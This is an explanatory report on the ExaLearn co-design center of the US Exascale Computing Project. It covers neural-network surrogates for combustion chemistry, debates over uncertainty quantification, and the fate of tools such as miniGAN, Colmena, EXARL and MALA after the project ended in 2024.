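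The overview paper contains no results from the comparison. The center showed that it could run both methods on these submodels, but not whether the lost correlations made much difference to predicted flame speeds.

### Reduced chemistry

Flame speed is a single number, but a detailed simulation has to track the temperature and the amount of every chemical species. Alexander and colleagues planned to extend the uncertainty work to compressed descriptions of this chemistry. They mention principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of variables that account for most of the variation in the data. If temperature and water vapor always rise together, one component can represent both.

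Casey pursued this with Simone Venturi, also of Sandia. In *Constructing Surrogates for Combustion Chemistry*, Venturi and Casey (2022) kept the usual fluid-flow calculation and sought to replace only the chemistry. In preliminary tests, a network using 10 components instead of the full 20 reproduced the solutions with little error.

Their main paper on the subject, Venturi and Casey (2022), in *SVD Perspectives for Augmenting DeepONet Flexibility and Interpretability*, examines a kind of network called a DeepONet. It predicts how a quantity x changes over time, t, from its starting conditions, x₀:

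x(t) ≈ b₁(x₀)ψ₁(t) + … + b_p(x₀)ψ_p(t)

In a DeepONet, the trunk network learns a set of basic curves (ψ), and the branch network learns how much of each curve to use (b). Singular value decomposition (SVD), the mathematics behind principal component analysis, also builds approximations by adding up basic curves. Venturi and Casey used this similarity to work out why DeepONets struggle with ignition.

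A hot mixture ignites sooner than a cooler one, but their temperature curves have similar shapes. A fixed set of basic curves handles this badly because it has to produce a steep rise at many different times. SVD needed 5 to 32 curves to capture 95% of the variation, depending on the variable. In flexDeepONet, Venturi and Casey added a small network that stretches or compresses time so that the ignition curves line up before the trunk processes them.

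They tested it on hydrogen burning in air at constant pressure, with 19 variables (the temperature and 18 species). The training data came from 500 simulations with starting temperatures between 1,000 and 2,000 kelvin, each recorded at 500 moments.

| Network | Trainable parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepONet, 20 curves per variable | 297,160 | Oscillations around steep changes |
| DeepONet, 32 curves per variable | 738,131 | Oscillations around steep changes |
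| flexDeepONet | 34,038 | Oscillations removed |

The 95% reduction in parameters that Venturi and Casey report is relative to the larger DeepONet. Relative to the smaller one, the reduction is about 89%. Accuracy improved for most variables but not for a few species whose curves barely stretch in time. The test had no flow or spatial variation, so it did not show how errors would build up inside a full combustion simulation.

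The paper is about accuracy and compression. It gives no uncertainty bands for the chemistry, but suggests a probabilistic form of principal component analysis as a future way to represent limited information. Casey and Venturi's April 2022 talk, *Probabilistic Neural Network Surrogates for Reduced-Order Dynamics in Reacting Flows*, addressed uncertainty and reduced chemistry together, though Sandia's entry for the talk has no abstract.

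Venturi and Casey acknowledge the Exascale Computing Project in both the paper and the slides, but do not name ExaLearn. Their work follows the direction ExaLearn announced in 2021, and one researcher was involved in both, but it is safer to attribute the work to the wider project.

### How do researchers judge these methods now?

Monte Carlo dropout is now less well regarded as a measure of uncertainty. Pash and colleagues say it takes little computation and is easy to use, but does not quantify uncertainty in the network's parameters. *AI surrogate models interpretability and uncertainty quantification* (2025), a set of slides, describes it as "not really Bayesian". The slides also describe variational inference as a stand-in for the real posterior, and sampling methods such as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as very slow and excessive for real applications. The criticism of sampling matters less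 for ExaLearn, which used it to check a less computationally demanding method on small submodels.

Even perfect sampling would not settle how uncertain the predictions are, because the posterior depends on the prior. Pash and colleagues point out that an engineer may know what a reasonable flame looks like but not what a reasonable value for an individual network weight would be. They also had to add a separate technique to make their networks behave sensibly outside the training data. Hinds, Koermer and Geyer likewise emphasize in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) that scientific predictions must stay reliable when data are scarce or conditions change.

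It is also difficult to carry the uncertainty through to the final result. Suppose a simulation averages flame speed over 10,000 cells, each with a standard deviation of 0.016 m/s. If the errors were independent, they would mostly cancel, leaving a standard deviation of 0.00016 m/s in the average. But every cell uses the same network, and if it is wrong in the same direction everywhere, the full 0.016 m/s remains. One remedy is to draw a single set of weights, use it throughout a simulation, then repeat the simulation with other sets, but this multiplies the computation that the network was supposed to reduce.

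Pash and colleagues did not put their network into a working flow simulation, leaving that for later. In *Uncertainty-aware Machine Learning Surrogates for Scientific Applications* (2025), Safta, Sargsyan and Robbe at Sandia still invited research on how a surrogate's uncertainty affects the quantities scientists want to predict.

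## What became of the work after the Exascale Computing Project ended?

The Exascale Computing Project finished its technical work between the end of 2023 and March 2024, and ExaLearn closed with it. ECP's leaders listed several programs that would maintain the project's software, but none replaced ExaLearn. Sandia archived miniGAN in April 2024, while researchers at Argonne and the University of Chicago kept developing Colmena, which uses machine learning to steer simulations.

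### The last months

Lori Diachin of Livermore, the project's director, described how it closed in *DOE Exascale Computing Project* (2024), a final update for the Department of Energy's computing advisers. ECP extended its schedule twice, by three months each time, because access to the exascale machines was delayed. Most teams therefore worked until the end of 2023. On April 17, 2024, reviewers agreed that the project, which cost about $1.8 billion, had met its performance targets and was ready for the department to declare it complete.

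Four teams, including an ExaLearn team working on nuclear fusion, kept working on AI demonstrations on the Frontier supercomputer until March 31, 2024. In a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped fusion machine, magnetic fields hold a very hot plasma in place. Sometimes the plasma suddenly escapes control, which can damage the machine. The fusion team wanted to train fast surrogate models on detailed Frontier simulations and use them to predict these disruptions. Diachin described a real-time test on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, only as a goal. ECP's AI extension cost $1.8 million, about a tenth of a percent of the project's total.

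Another group put disruption software into DIII-D's control system. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence/Deep Learning FRNN Software for Prediction & Real-Time Control* describes the project, which also involved training a surrogate model. But the project had its own federal award, from September 2022 to August 2025, and its similar subject is not enough to count it as a test of ExaLearn's work.

### Who would pay for the software?

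In September 2018, the month of ExaLearn's kickoff, the Office of Science asked the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee (2020) which parts of ECP should move into other programs when the project ended. Even so, Diachin's lessons learned include the lack of a coordinated plan for after ECP, which distracted staff and led some key people to leave. About half of the application teams kept at least 50% of their ECP funding, but Diachin gave no such figure for the co-design centers.

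Software needs money even when nobody is adding to it, because a new computer or a new version of Python can break it. Hal Finkel, a research official at the Department of Energy, explained in *Software Stewardship and a Next-Generation Software Stack* (2024) that research grants are often short and do not cover this work. The department gave six groups a total of $720,000 for one year to plan for the upkeep. Michael Heroux of Sandia led one of them, PESO.

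PESO and most of the other groups then joined the Consortium for the Advancement of Scientific Software, which the department funded after ECP. Some members had duties close to ExaLearn's work. RAPIDS and FASTMath were to look after packages for mathematics, data and machine learning, and SWAS was to support workflow software. These programs could have helped ExaLearn's tools, but Diachin did not name any of those tools among their responsibilities.

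AMReX, from another ECP co-design center, was better placed to continue after ECP ended. It helps simulations concentrate their computing effort where fine detail matters most. *AMReX and pyAMReX* (2024) acknowledges support from FASTMath and Berkeley's internal research fund as well as ECP. No application needs miniGAN to run, but applications such as WarpX, which simulates particle accelerators, are built on AMReX, so their developers have a strong reason to keep it working.

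A year after ECP closed, the department's supercomputing centers still had many of the problems that ExaLearn had worked on. In *Post Exascale Software in the ASCR Facilities Ecosystem* (2025), a task force from these centers found that workflows combining simulation with AI were much less mature than other AI software. Support for AI frameworks varied considerably between hardware makers, and there was no standard approach to uncertainty. Colmena, miniGAN's portable kernels and the combustion study had addressed these three problems, respectively.

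The ASCR Facilities Software Task Force recommended adapting industry's AI software for scientific supercomputers. Its examples of existing software include PyTorch, TensorFlow, Ray and Horovod, but nothing from ExaLearn. The list is illustrative, so the omission is weak evidence about any one tool, but it fits the task force's broader finding that industry now develops much of the AI software scientists use.

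### What happened to each tool?

Sandia made the miniGAN repository read-only on April 11, 2024, six days before ECP's final review. It contained 12 commits, or saved sets of changes, and the program was still at version 1.0.0, with its benchmarks and Kokkos Kernels sections unfinished. Anyone can still copy and modify the code under its open-source license. Ellis and Rajamanickam had tested miniGAN with Python 3.5.2 and PyTorch 1.3.1. Python's developers stopped supporting version 3.5 in 2020, so a new user would probably have to update miniGAN before running it.

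The work may have stopped for reasons besides lack of money. A program that imitates GAN training becomes less useful for choosing hardware as scientists adopt other kinds of generative model. In *ExaLearn Expands Horizons with Surrogate Modeling*, which Berkeley Lab published as ExaLearn was winding down, the machine learning engineer Peter Harrington recalls that GANs were the leading generative models "at the time" but were very hard to train. The same training run could succeed or fail depending on the random numbers it started from.

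**Colmena** is the clearest case of an ExaLearn tool that outlasted the center. *Employing Artificial Intelligence to Steer Exascale Workflows with Colmena* (Ward, Pauloski and colleagues, 2024) describes its use on exascale machines for chemistry, biophysics and materials science, and credits ExaLearn in the acknowledgments. All nine authors worked at Argonne or the University of Chicago.

Much of the newer work dealt with moving data. By default, every result in Colmena passes through a single process, the Task Server, and large results can slow it down. Colmena can instead send a short reference, which the receiving program uses to fetch the data when it needs them. If 1,000 simulations each produced 100 megabytes, for example, the Task Server would handle 1,000 short references instead of 100 gigabytes. Ward and colleagues report that this can deliver notice of a finished task about 100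 times sooner, so the steering program can start the next simulation before the data arrive.

Kothe (2025), a former ECP director who moved to Sandia, lists this kind of computational steering among the gaps in ECP's software work. He writes that the project had not directly considered it and that AI was making it more relevant. Colmena was a partial exception, though it came from a co-design center rather than ECP's main software program.

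By 2021 the team had four applications running on EXARL, its reinforcement learning software. The Exascale Computing Project (ECP) poster lists them as controlling temperature for block copolymers, controlling an accelerator at Fermilab, designing water clusters, and balancing a pole on a cart, which is a standard exercise. The team planned to run EXARL on larger parts of a supercomputer. ECP's closing account still describes the copolymer work as an initial use case and gives no plan for maintaining EXARL.

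Brian Van Essen led LBANN, a deep learning toolkit, as a Livermore project outside ExaLearn. The cosmology team that used it also learned to turn coarse simulations into detailed ones. According to Berkeley Lab's article, the team could produce in milliseconds a 10-terabyte simulation that would normally take millions of hours on the Perlmutter supercomputer. That time can hardly include saving the result, because writing 10 terabytes in 10 milliseconds would require a petabyte per second, far beyond any supercomputer's storage system. The article gives no error figures for the detailed versions.

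ExaLearn's data portal was a searchable catalog of its training data, stored at Argonne, including more than a terabyte of simulated universes for CosmoFlow. Nugent told Gibson in 2019 that the center was making all its datasets public. In its closing account, the Exascale Computing Project described the catalog but did not name anyone to run it afterward. That matters because data storage at the department's computing centers is often temporary and archives vary in quality, as the task force noted.

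### Did ExaLearn combine its four kinds of learning?

ECP, which funded the center, concluded that the ExaLearn team had "met and exceeded their goals" but gave no measurements with that conclusion. ECP did score its software products on how well they had been put to use in other software and on its machines. By February 2024, 76 products had together earned 55 of a possible 68 points, above the required 34, but Diachin did not give separate results for ExaLearn.

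The center's four formal goals concerned software and co-design, and a team could meet them without reaching the more ambitious aim that Alexander and colleagues described in their 2021 overview paper. They wanted to solve a problem that needed surrogates, inverse methods, control and design together, in one application area such as fusion, combustion engines or wind farms.

In fusion, for example, an inverse method could estimate the state of the plasma from sensor readings. A surrogate could predict how the plasma would change, and a control policy could adjust the magnets in response. A design method could choose which magnet layout to simulate next. Errors would pass from one part to another, so if the inverse method got the plasma's state wrong, even a perfect surrogate would start from incorrect data.

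Several projects combined two or three of the four:

| Application | Kinds of learning | Reported progress | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmology | Surrogates, inverse problems | Working networks for each | Berkeley Lab |
| Fermilab accelerator | Surrogates, control | Reinforcement learning on a simulated accelerator | Exascale Computing Project |
| Fusion | Surrogates, control | Work on Frontier; real-time test planned | Diachin |
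| Epidemics | Surrogates, control, design | Under way, with no results given | Berkeley Lab |

The epidemic project came closest to combining surrogates, control, design and inverse problems. Nugent's team wanted a surrogate good enough to help officials choose policies that would limit the spread of a new virus. Nugent said they were already using the first three together, along with reinforcement learning, but did not mention inverse problems. Estimating a virus's rate of spread from case counts is an inverse problem that would have fit naturally into the project. The results that ECP reported at the end include no published demonstration of all four together.

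ECP's structure may have contributed to this. Diachin noted that bringing research programs into the project had favored short-term goals over long-term ones. Combining four methods that different laboratories had developed for different problems was a long-term goal, and it was not one of ECP's criteria for success.

### What else did the Sandia researchers work on?

Tiernan Casey continued to study learned models of combustion, with support from ECP. Siva Rajamanickam worked on Kokkos Kernels, the library that miniGAN was meant to bring into machine learning. *Paving the Way to ExaScale*, a poster by Trott, Lebrun-Grandie and colleagues with a timeline running to 2023, lists Rajamanickam first among the library's developers and notes that most of the development was still at Sandia. More than half of ECP's C++ programs used the wider Kokkos system. ECP funded Kokkos separately from ExaLearn,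 and Kokkos's success in conventional simulations did not depend on miniGAN.

Ellis and Rajamanickam also worked on MALA (Materials Learning Algorithms), which uses neural networks to predict how electrons behave in a material. The usual method, density functional theory, requires computation that grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so a sample with 40 times as many atoms takes about 64,000 times as much computation. MALA's developers wanted the computation to grow only in proportion to the number of atoms.

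MALA divides the material into a fine grid. At each point, the network takes in 91 numbers describing the surrounding atoms and predicts the local density of states, which is the number of electron states available there at each energy. MALA then calculates the material's total energy from these predictions.

In *Accelerating Finite-Temperature Kohn-Sham Density Functional Theory with Deep Neural Networks*, Ellis, Fiedler and colleagues (2021) trained one network on 12 arrangements of aluminum atoms at the melting point, half of them liquid and half solid. Its average error in total energy was 13.0 millielectronvolts per atom for the liquid and 31.6 for the solid. (These figures match the paper's table and Rajamanickam's later slides, but the paper's text swaps them.) Both errors are below 43.4, the usual threshold for "chemical accuracy", though the team tested only three arrangements of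 each kind.

The network took 54 seconds for each arrangement. Preparing its inputs and calculating the energy from its outputs brought the total to about 72 minutes. Ellis and colleagues had not yet optimized those steps and expected large improvements.

MALA is a surrogate model, and two ExaLearn participants worked on it while the center was active. But Ellis and colleagues acknowledge German research funding and do not mention ECP or ExaLearn. In *Enabling Science Simulations with Scalable Computational Frameworks for Scientific Computing* (2021), Rajamanickam presents MALA as an emerging framework alongside Kokkos and Trilinos (Sandia's collection of mathematical software), without mentioning ExaLearn or miniGAN. Ideas likely passed between the two efforts, since they shared people and methods, but the evidence supports treating MALA as parallel work rather than a product of the center.
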